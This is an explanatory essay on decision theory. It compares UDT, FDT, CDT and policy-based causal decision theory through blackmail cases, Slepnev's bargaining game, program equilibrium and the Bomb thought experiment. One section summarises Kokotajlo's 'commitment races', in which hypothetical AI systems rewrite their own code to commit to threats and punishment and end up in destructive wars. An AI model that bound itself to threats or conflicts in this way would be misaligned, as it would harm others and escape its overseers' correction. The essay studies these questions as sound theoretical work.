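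Wei Dai raises a different problem in a comment on MacAskill's article. A person who cares only about herself may reason that if she is a simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice can matter to her only if she is real. She will then choose as though she were real. Dai says that UDT in effect requires an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. Dai sees this as a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly have such selfish values, but sees no reason to build an AI system with them.

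The argument would cover every highly accurate predictor if accurate prediction required simulation. Neal argues that only a simulation of a person's thoughts could predict her choice almost perfectly. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. CDT would then recommend taking one box. Neal concludes that CDT is right about both kinds of predictor.

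Neal's conclusion is harder to extend to programs, because the researcher in Retro Blackmail may be able to predict the system by reasoning about its code instead of running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, since the prediction matches whatever the agent does. An agent that accepts this again relies on a judgement about which processes are relevantly like itself.

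### Choosing which program to be

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares suppose anything impossible at all. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", which is an ordinary claim that might have been true. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, develops a theory along these lines called policy-based causal decision theory. The agent doesn't ask what would happen if its own algorithm had a different output. It asks what would happen if it had a different algorithm, and counts only the causal effects:

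EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(Policy = one that takes action a here)) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

In Newcomb's problem, the policy is a cause of both the prediction and the agent's action, so the agent takes one box. In XOR Blackmail, the policy affects the prediction but not whether the house has termites, so the owner refuses to pay. All the arrows in the graph stand for physical causes, so evaluating a policy doesn't require imagining that a mathematical truth is false.

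Barnett answers objections to choosing policies in this way. One is that an agent is given its policy and has no choice about it. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of choices, so an agent that is free to choose an action is also free to choose among the policies that contain it. Another objection is that asking what sort of agent to be changes the subject, since the agent already faces a particular problem. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an action for that problem and differs only in how it evaluates the action.

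The third objection is that it can be foolish to do what you should have committed yourself to doing. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you registered for the discount last year. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. You cannot remember whether you registered. If you follow the remaining step of that plan, you will join even if you almost certainly never registered, and you will lose $50 if you didn't. Barnett avoids this by letting policies differ only in the action now under consideration. Whether you registered is then an uncertain fact outside your policy. If the probability that you registered is p, the expected value of joining is $100 × p − $50, so you should join only if p is more than one half. Barnett argues that this restriction on policies isn't arbitrary, because if you are unsure what you did, your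 present policy cannot have settled it.

Barnett considers a related example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which it seems rational to become irrational. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, but the robber may well kill the man and his children afterwards so that they cannot report his car's number plate. The man takes a drug that makes him too crazy to respond to threats. Barnett accepts that the man should take the drug, but denies that what he does next is irrational, since it is part of the best policy. The man needs the drug only because the robber, unlike Newcomb's predictor, cannot tell what his policy is. Even without the drug, a man who followed this theory would keep quiet about the number plate.

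Barnett also rejects Soares and Fallenstein's claim that a system that uses a causal theory to select policies must pay in Retro Blackmail. They disagree about when the policy begins. Soares and Fallenstein count only effects that come after the system starts running, when its original code is already in the past. Barnett treats the original code as the policy. Both the researcher's copy and the system's later behaviour come from that code, so a different policy would have caused a different prediction. The system therefore refuses to pay, as its programmers would have wanted by CDT's own standard.

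This solution requires a rule for locating the policy, since otherwise the agent could claim control over anything that shaped it. If physics is deterministic, for example, the state of the early universe already fixed what the agent would choose. Barnett proposes that the policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure. That could be a file or pseudocode on a napkin, but not the programmer who thought of the procedure.

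Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that follows it. That algorithm is the policy of both machines, so they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" and the students happen to build identical machines. Each machine's policy then originates in its own student's design, and neither design affects the other, so both machines defect and get a payoff of 1 each. Two followers of FDT would have got 2 each.

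A blackmailer could exploit this. If he wrote his own program from general principles and it happened to match the trading system's, he could use it to predict the system without having its code. The system's policy would not cause his prediction, so a system that used Barnett's theory would pay him. Barnett avoids counterpossibles by ignoring logical dependence that has no common physical source.

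It can also be unclear what belongs to the policy. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion influences whether a person smokes. If the lesion counted as part of her policy, she would have to treat her chance of cancer as something she controls, and she would give up smoking even though quitting wouldn't lower that chance. Barnett thinks the lesion should count only as an influence, but admits that the general distinction looks "worryingly arbitrary".

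## When the blackmailer also chooses a policy

In the examples so far, the victim chooses a policy and the blackmailer responds to it. But a blackmailer can choose a policy too. The researcher with the virus might resolve to deploy it against every trading system he finds, even those he expects to refuse, hoping that systems that learn of this will pay.

Suppose the system either pays or refuses, and the researcher threatens either all systems or only those that would pay. The table gives the system's result, then the researcher's, in millions of dollars.

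| | Researcher threatens only payers | Researcher threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| System pays | −100, +100 | −100, +100 |
| System refuses | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |

If the system refuses and the researcher threatens only payers, neither can do better by switching alone. The system would lose $100 million if it started paying, and the researcher would lose $150 million if he started threatening everyone. This pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for the system to pay and the researcher to threaten everyone, because refusing would cost the system another $50 million and the researcher already gets all he asks for. Since there are two equilibria, knowing that each side has chosen the best policy given the other's doesn't settle who yields.

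The researcher has the weaker position in the second equilibrium. Against any given system, threatening everyone never earns him more than threatening only payers, and it costs him $150 million if the system refuses. Threatening everyone benefits him only if it persuades systems to pay when they would otherwise have refused. He should give up the policy if the system will refuse whatever he does, and the system should pay if he will threaten it whatever it does, so each would like the other to treat their policy as fixed.

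The earlier advice was to refuse researchers who can read the system's code and pay those who can't. That works only if nobody can move from one group to the other. Otherwise, a researcher who has the code should delete it, or pretend he never had it, so that the system pays him $100 million. A system that foresees this has a reason to refuse even some blackmailers who seem unable to predict it, though it will lose $150 million whenever it refuses one who really can't.

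### Slepnev's game

Being good at prediction can be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but he has heard that it is a powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him and finds that writing 1 will earn it $1, while any other number will earn it nothing. It writes 1. (The human stops at 9 because if he wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it did, and would have no reason to cooperate.)

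Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. The human picks the pair because the agent adapts to him. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and suggest that the human has something like a first-mover advantage.

The agent doesn't condition on its observations, but it does treat the result of its simulation as a fact it must respond to. It could instead write 5 whatever the result. Whether that is better depends on why people write 9. Suppose a fraction f of them would write 5 if they expected the agent to insist on 5, and the rest would write 9 anyway. An agent that always adapts gets $1 from everyone. An agent that always writes 5 gets $5 × f on average, so it does better if f is above 20%.

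The human's trick can work even with an imperfect predictor. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* simplifies the game so that each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2, and both get nothing if both choose 2. If the predictor is right with probability p, choosing 2 is worth 2p to the human and choosing 1 is worth 1, so he should choose 2 whenever p is above one half. A commenter points out that he could get the same result by showing his number and leaving the room before the other player chooses.

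In the comments on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an AI researcher considers how Slepnev's game would turn out under infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all fail to describe the world exactly. The researcher expects such agents, at least if they play repeatedly, to waste almost nothing, so their numbers would add up to about 10. The researcher also expects the split to depend on their priors, and nothing in the theory would favour 5 and 5 over 9 and 1.

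### Racing to commit

If the player who adapts gets the smaller share, each player has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this is dangerous. He is concerned with agents he calls consequentialists, who judge their options only by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's malicious behaviour created the situation. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in and not retaliate, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

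His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. The order in which the agents learn about each other matters, not the chronological order of events. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own choice.

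Commitments can also conflict long after the agents make them. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

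The two solutions can divide the same money very differently. Suppose systems A and B can share $100 million, but A has no use for more than $50 million. The Nash solution gives each of them $50 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so A gets $33.3 million and B gets $66.7 million. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and the demands add up to almost $117 million.

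Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could make such foolish commitments. They would be weighing a reason to think longer against a reason to commit at once, and the second could make them commit before they were wise enough to see the danger. They would do better collectively if everyone learned more first, but each gains individually by committing early.

Another objection is that AI systems may seldom make serious threats or fight destructive wars over them, since people seldom do. Kokotajlo thinks this comparison understates the risk. A program can commit itself by altering its code, which is easier than swearing lifelong revenge, and others may find its commitment more credible. The program may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. And people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

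Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, so the same pressure could lead agents to become updateless too early. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

Defenders of updatelessness can answer that an agent that selects policies has no reason to avoid information, so it lacks the fear of learning that drives the race. If reacting to what it learns about its opponent would let the opponent exploit it, it selects a policy of not reacting.

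This is correct, but it moves the problem to the choice of policy. The agent must decide from its prior which information its actions should depend on. If its action depends on what the other driver does, she can exploit it, but if it ignores what she does, it may crash into someone who can't be deterred. Two agents who each think most drivers are timid will both choose to go straight whatever happens, and they will crash even though each chose the best policy by its own prior. Thinking harder about the opponent before choosing doesn't clearly help, because the opponent may anticipate this and commit to going straight, expecting a thoughtful agent to swerve.

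An agent could compromise by being updateless about observations but updating on the results of its own calculations. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking, but it would be the agent that gets $1 in Slepnev's game. Very intelligent agents might find some way to coordinate, but their opponents would be more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go makes it easier for a player to beat today's human champion but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

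*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

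An agent might instead allow itself to reconsider its policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, a normal predictor swerves. But Alice has never considered that a predictor might be "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is, until she sees him going straight. A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan, while an open-minded one works out what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If that probability is high enough, Alice swerves.

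A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight, which puts the idea into her head. The post therefore considers a second version of open-mindedness, in which Alice keeps her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable. This version can require her to risk a crash that she should avoid according to her revised prior. The post favors the first version, even though others will sometimes exploit it.

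### Refusing some of the time

So far each victim has either paid or refused, but a victim can also leave the matter partly to chance. Suppose a blackmailer gains d if the victim pays and loses c if she refuses. If she pays with probability q, he expects to gain q × d − (1 − q) × c. He profits from threatening her only if

q > c / (c + d)

In Mechanical Blackmail, c is $1,000,000 and d is $1,000, which gives the earlier threshold of about 99.9%. Even a victim who refuses two threats in a thousand is not worth threatening, because the blackmailer would lose an average of $1,002 per threat.

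The advantage of refusing so rarely is that she loses much less if someone threatens her anyway.

| Victim's policy | Does the threat pay the blackmailer? | Her average loss if he threatens her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| Refuse with probability 0.2% | No | $2,998 |
| Always refuse | No | $1,000,000 |

Always refusing stops being worthwhile once one in a thousand blackmailers would threaten her regardless of her policy, but refusing 0.2% of the time is better than always paying even if nearly a third of them would. The trading system gains less from refusing only some of the time, because the researcher needs only a 60% chance of payment. To deter the researcher, the system would have to refuse about 41% of the time, and it would then lose $120.5 million on average to a researcher who threatened it regardless. Refusing that often is better than always paying if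 fewer than 83% of researchers would threaten it regardless, while always refusing is better than always paying only if fewer than two thirds would.

All this assumes that the blackmailer maximises expected value. A small chance of refusal won't deter one who is committed to threatening everyone or who enjoys carrying out threats. It also assumes that he can estimate the victim's probability of refusing but can't predict what she will do on a particular occasion. If he could foresee the result of her randomising, he would threaten her only when she was going to pay. And few blackmailers could tell a person who refuses 0.2% of the time from one who never does. She could refuse 10% of the time to make her policy easier to detect, but then she would lose about $100,900 on average to a blackmailer who threatened her anyway.

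Partial refusal also works poorly if a failed threat costs the blackmailer little. With c at $100 and d at $1,000, he profits on average if she pays more than 9.1% of the time, so she would have to refuse about 91% of the time to deter him.

The same method can limit the damage in bargaining. In Slepnev's game, an agent that considers an even split fair could respond to a 9 by writing 1 with probability 55% and 5 otherwise. The human would then expect $4.95 from writing 9 and $5 from writing 5. If he writes 9 anyway, the agent gets an average of 55 cents instead of nothing. Systems A and B could similarly avoid making war certain. When A demands $50 million, B can accept with probability just under two thirds, so that A expects slightly less than the $33.3 million B considers fair. They would still fail to agree more than a third of the time, but neither would gain from a more demanding idea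 of fairness.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing blackmail requires some way of recognising it. A baker who charges $3 for a loaf is also telling his customer that she will go without something unless she pays, but she shouldn't refuse on principle to deal with him.

The simplest proposal is to compare the situation with a default. The baker leaves his customer no worse off than if he had never spoken to her, whereas the researcher's virus leaves the trading system worse off than if he had left it alone. But the default can be unclear. Suppose a man has cleared the snow from his neighbour's path every winter, and this year he says he will stop unless she pays him. This is a threat if the default is what happened last winter, but an offer if the default is having no such neighbour.

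Another proposal is to ask whether the other party would still do the harmful thing if he knew nobody would ever pay him to stop. In the exchange under *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, a defender of FDT gives the example of someone who likes turning metal into paperclips. An FDT agent who hates paperclips would pay him to stop, because he isn't making them in order to be paid. The agent wouldn't pay someone who took up the hobby only to extract money from her. The baker passes this test too, since he would rather keep the loaf for another customer than give it away.

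Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 to its owner and $300,000 to the only possible buyer. The owner demands $290,000 and says he will refuse anything less. If the buyer offers $280,000, refusing costs him $80,000, and he would do so only to get a higher price. Under the second proposal this is a threat, yet the buyer is $10,000 better off giving in than if she had never met him. His demand has the same structure as writing 9 in Slepnev's game. To call it unfair, we need to know what price is fair, and systems A and B had answered that question differently.

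An agent who changes his own values is a still harder case. One participant in the exchange says he has made it his goal to make followers of FDT look stupid, and blackmails them to do it. He wins if they pay, and is happy to hurt them if they refuse. By now he would carry out the threat whatever he expected, so the second proposal seems to count him as someone to trade with. The defender of FDT replies that whether to pay depends on how he came to have this goal. If he adopted it to get money out of such agents, they should refuse, because then nobody would gain by adopting it. If he simply has it, they should pay. The first participant answers that people might adopt it anyway.

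So two people with the same desires and the same plan may call for different responses, depending on their history. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would treat them alike. An agent that selects policies can treat them differently because its policy affects how many people of each kind it meets. But it has to guess which kind it is facing, and the person who changed his values has good reason to hide the change.

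Policy selection can also work without a definition of blackmail, because the earlier test for refusing needs only the probabilities of a demand and the sums at stake. On this view, "blackmail" is a convenient name for demands that refusal discourages. But the agent can then no longer settle hard cases by classifying them. It has to predict how other people would respond to its policy, and they may be choosing policies too.

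### Agents that read each other's code

The strategic problem might seem easier if both sides could inspect each other's policies. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld discusses games in which each player submits a computer program to play for them and each program can read the other's code before choosing. He suggests these games could become a fairly literal model of real dealings, for instance if charities published the code of the AI systems that decide their donations.

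His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. In the ordinary game, both take the $1. If the players instead submit programs that can read each other, a player can submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both submit it, each gets $3. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the opponent's program would then defect and leave the player who switched with at most $1. A player can therefore use a program to commit to cooperating conditionally, without committing before the other side does.

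But both programs defect if just one of them has an extra space or is written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. Other simple checks are also easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and believes that the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this part of the problem with programs that reason about what they can prove about each other. These programs can cooperate even if their code is different, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Oesterheld says that researchers generally want such robustness but haven't made it a formal requirement for an equilibrium.

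These results show that mutual inspection makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player could gain by replacing their own program. Both equilibria in the blackmail table also remain equilibria when the players can read each other's code. If the researcher submits "threaten everyone" and the system's designers submit "pay", neither has a reason to change. The Prisoner's Dilemma at least has an obvious cooperative outcome that players can write their programs to reach. In Slepnev's game, if one program demands 9 and the other demands 5, both players get nothing, even if the programs can analyze each other perfectly.

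### Copies in different roles

Even agents that share a program can fail to coordinate if they are in different positions. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example in which someone copies an agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and has them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy knows its own role, and the guard's payoffs are always 1 higher.

| Guard | Inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
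|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The version of FDT that chooses one action at a time has the same weakness here as UDT1 in Dai's game with numbered copies. The guard considers only the shared decision function's output for "you are the guard", not its output for "you are the inmate". It therefore treats the inmate's action as independent of its own and defects, because defecting is worth more whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, and they get 0 and −1.

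If the agent had known before the copying that this would happen, it would have wanted both copies to cooperate and would have chosen to follow a theory other than FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about CDT. According to the post, it doesn't help to reply that the two outputs probably come from some common piece of reasoning, because FDT sets the guard's output directly and cuts its connection to whatever produced it.

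Choosing a whole policy also solves this problem, because each row of the table is then one policy, and mutual cooperation has the highest average. The post now includes a correction saying its argument may not apply to the version of FDT that chooses policies.

This solution relies on both players using the same program, and outsiders can take advantage of agents that expect to meet copies of themselves. Suppose 99 followers of FDT and one follower of CDT meet in random pairs to play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. Nobody can tell which theory their partner follows. A follower of FDT is about 99% likely to be facing another, so it cooperates and gets 1.98 on average. The follower of CDT defects and gets 3. It would get only 2 if it switched to FDT, so it has a reason not to switch. But if more than about half the group followed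 CDT, the rest would do better to defect as well, and then everyone would get 1.

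## When following the policy hurts the agent who follows it

An agent that selects policies will sometimes knowingly choose an option that is worse for it than another. On average, across the cases it might face, it does at least as well as an agent that decides after updating. But by the time it acts, it often knows which case it is in, and it follows its policy even if the policy does badly in that case. Critics such as MacAskill and Schwarz think a theory of rational choice cannot require this of anyone.

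### A threat that arrives by mistake

In the version of Mechanical Blackmail where the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, Fiona, who follows FDT, could be one of them. Paying would cost her $1,000, and refusing would cost her $1,000,000. She refuses because that policy is better on average, though only by $100, and so she loses $999,000 more than if she had paid.

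Yudkowsky and Soares defend her refusal by arguing that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent that refuses. They also argue that she would not want to switch to CDT just until the letter is dealt with, because she imagines that if her decision procedure made such exceptions, a blackmailer would foresee them and threaten her more often.

The letter shows that the blackmailer expected Fiona to pay, and she can tell that this forecast was wrong only because she is going to refuse. If she paid, it would have been correct. A defender of refusing can therefore say that paying wouldn't save a refuser from a rare error, because it would make her an ordinary payer, whom the blackmailer threatens every time. A critic can accept all of this and still point out that, once the letter has arrived, the ordinary payer ends up $999,000 richer than Fiona.

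### A coin toss already lost

A better blackmailer would make fewer mistakes, and a perfect one would never harm a refuser. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a game in which the best policy loses money half the time even if the predictor is perfect. Omega, the usual name in this literature for an extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails, explains the rules and asks for the money.

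A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega's prediction is right more than 50.5% of the time. UDT therefore recommends paying. Followers of CDT and EDT first condition on tails, after which paying only makes them $100 poorer, so they refuse.

Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. You had not heard of the game before the coin landed, so you could not have committed to paying, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic. Even if physics produces many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so almost no version of you gets the $10,000.

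Refusing blackmail makes blackmail less likely, but no policy makes the coin less likely to land tails. Omega asks payers and refusers for money equally often, and payers lose money whenever it asks. The problem is easier to see when the loss is worse than a hundred dollars. Suppose Omega asks you to give up a hand if the coin lands tails, and saves your life if it lands heads, but only if you would have given up the hand on tails. Agreeing is the better policy if you value your life more than your hand. But if the coin lands tails, your life was never in danger, and following the policy means losing a hand.

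The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game in which Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob, who then says how likely he thinks it is to be high. For illustration, suppose the two cards are equally likely and Alice loses p² dollars when Bob says p. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, and Bob understands how she thinks, he will conclude that any card she hides is high. She will then lose $1 whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents a game. The best policy therefore requires her to hide a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

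A commenter on MacAskill's article argues that if innocent people always say they are innocent, a guilty person who stays silent has effectively confessed. Someone who wants to be able to keep silent if she ever commits a crime should therefore keep silent now, while she is innocent. People do behave like this, but they usually expect more questions later, which gives them an ordinary reason to do it. That reason is missing for Alice, who plays only once, and in Nesov's game, which happens only once.

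### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case of this kind. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would have put nothing in it. She made the prediction by simulating you, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining all this. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

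FDT recommends taking Left, according to MacAskill, who thinks this is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT.

The calculation from the prior is short. Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Left finds a bomb there with probability 10⁻²⁴, so the policy costs her D × 10⁻²⁴ on average. A policy of taking Right costs practically $100. The two are equal when

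D = $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

Taking Left is the better policy unless dying this way is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Most people accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands $100 will pick companies that he expects to pay, at least if he loses something when an attack fails. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing after an attack corresponds to taking Left when the bomb is in it. On this reading, Bomb is Mechanical Blackmail with a more accurate predictor and a more frightening penalty. The post describes the rare death as the downside of a policy that does well everywhere else.

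Some of the horror may come from the extreme numbers. A commenter on MacAskill's article suspects that most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes the case easier to think about, but the objection still applies. If the predictor is wrong less than about 9% of the time, taking Left is still the better policy, and someone who follows it after seeing the fine in the box will knowingly lose $1,000 when she could have lost $100.

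The recommendation also depends on trusting the predictor almost completely. Suppose you initially think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she puts a bomb in the box whatever she predicts. Taking Left is then the better policy only if death is less bad than losing $1 million, so most people should plan to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adds that anyone who found herself in such an unlikely situation should wonder whether she had gone mad. MacAskill can fairly reply that we may stipulate what the agent believes in a thought experiment, and that a correct theory should give an acceptable answer when those beliefs are true.

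### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would bring her should choose the action that gives her the most utility. He argues that expected utility theory exists to deal with uncertainty, so an agent who faces none doesn't need it and should simply take the best outcome available. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

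One objection is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever they count as their evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

The principle rules out both paying Omega after the coin lands tails and refusing the blackmailer once the program is running. It also supports Schwarz's view that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

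Several commenters reply that Guaranteed Payoffs gives the wrong answer in Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe with these figures. An agent is stranded in the desert and counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT would not pay, so the driver detects the lie and leaves them to die 99% of the time. On average, an agent with a policy of paying loses about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for one with a policy of not paying.

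Many people think the agent should pay the driver who rescued her from the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to the transparent boxes problem, where the common view is that she should take both boxes. They suspect that framing explains the difference, since people picture a death in the desert in the first story and money left in a box in the second. Refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved the agent's life.

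The last point also helps MacAskill. If people pay because they care about gratitude or keeping promises, paying gives them something they value, so they don't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. A fairer test would replace the driver with an unfeeling machine that requires you to burn the $1,000 when you arrive, because anyone who would still burn the money rejects the principle.

A commenter who worked at MIRI offers an example that doesn't involve a rescue. A good predictor bets his $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. Either of you can back out after losing, but he will pay you only if he predicts that you would have paid him. The bet is worth 50 cents on average to someone who pays her debts. A follower of Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, so the predictor won't pay her when she wins. MacAskill could respond that she needs a third party to hold the stakes. That would solve her problem,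 but someone who pays her debts doesn't need a third party.

### How the agent got there

In the comments on MacAskill's article, Demski questions the way Bomb begins. Demski thinks a decision problem should always specify a definite procedure that would put agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. Bomb's description includes the predictor's failure rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. If we run the procedure on many agents who would take Left, almost all of them find the box empty and save $100.

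Suppose MacAskill had said only that Left kills you and Right costs $100. Followers of CDT and EDT would treat this the same as his original problem, but an agent that selects policies would treat it differently and take Right.

MacAskill thinks it is strange to judge a choice by your prior beliefs. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that avocado is the best choice according to your prior, though you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy according to your prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. Using your prior instead of your updated beliefs would change which sandwich you choose only if how someone treats you depends on how you would respond to the taste.

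Demski also compares the person who finds a bomb to a gambler who takes a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The MIRI commenter says that we don't call people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. These comparisons show that a sensible policy can end badly. They defend taking Left less well, because the person in front of the boxes can still take Right and live, while the gambler and the passengers have nothing more to decide.

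An agent who follows the policy when it hurts her gives up what game theory calls subgame-optimality. One can draw a decision problem as a tree, with a branch for each thing that might happen. A strategy is subgame-optimal if it is best from every point in the tree onward, including points the agent is very unlikely to reach. Demski describes UDT, in single-player problems, as looking for the strategy that is best for the whole tree, without requiring it to be subgame-optimal. Guaranteed Payoffs keeps that requirement wherever the agent knows exactly what each action will bring.

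### What the simulation sees

Dai points out in another comment on MacAskill's article that Bomb is ambiguous. The predictor runs a simulation of you, but MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated person sees a bomb. The table assumes that you take Left whenever it is empty.

| What the simulation sees in Left | Your policy on seeing a bomb | If the prediction is right | If the prediction is wrong |
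|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Take Right | No bomb, you lose nothing | Bomb, you lose $100 |
| Nothing | Take Left | No bomb, you lose nothing | Bomb, you burn to death |
| A bomb | Take Right | Bomb, you lose $100 | No bomb, you lose nothing |
| A bomb | Take Left | No bomb, you lose nothing | Bomb, you burn to death |

If the predictor simulates you seeing an empty box, your response to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction. The best policy is then to take Right if there is a bomb, so UDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill. Their recommendations differ only if the predictor simulates you seeing a bomb.

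MacAskill probably needs that second version. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that if the predictor writes the note before running the simulation, the note cannot report what the simulation did. For the note to be informative, the predictor has to work out what you would do on reading it, and leave the note and the bomb only if you would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case this way, with transparent boxes and a predictor who forecasts what you would do if you saw a bomb.

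*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if the simulation sees a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation, so MacAskill is wrong to say that you take Left in full knowledge that you will burn. If you are the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

How much it helps to think you might be the simulation depends on what you expect yourself to do. Suppose you care about the real person and count only the effects of your choice. If you are sure you would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does, so you are almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. But if you are sure you would take Right, both see a bomb, and you are equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then save $100 if you are the simulation and kill you if you are real, so you should take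 Right. Either way, you should do what you already expected to do, and the argument gives you no reason to start with one expectation rather than the other. The argument also fails if the predictor can forecast your choice without simulating you.

A person who cares only about herself, not her copies, has even less reason to take Left, because she will choose as though she were real. Dai concedes that Right is the intuitively correct answer for her and that UDT cannot give it. UDT ranks whole histories of the world, but her preferences also depend on which person she is within a history.

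### Whether anyone was bound

Another commenter replies that even this person would have committed to taking Left if she had thought about it before opening her eyes. At that point she doesn't know whether there is a bomb, and if she is real, the commitment will almost certainly save her $100. On this view, taking Right seems sensible because she missed a chance to make a useful commitment.

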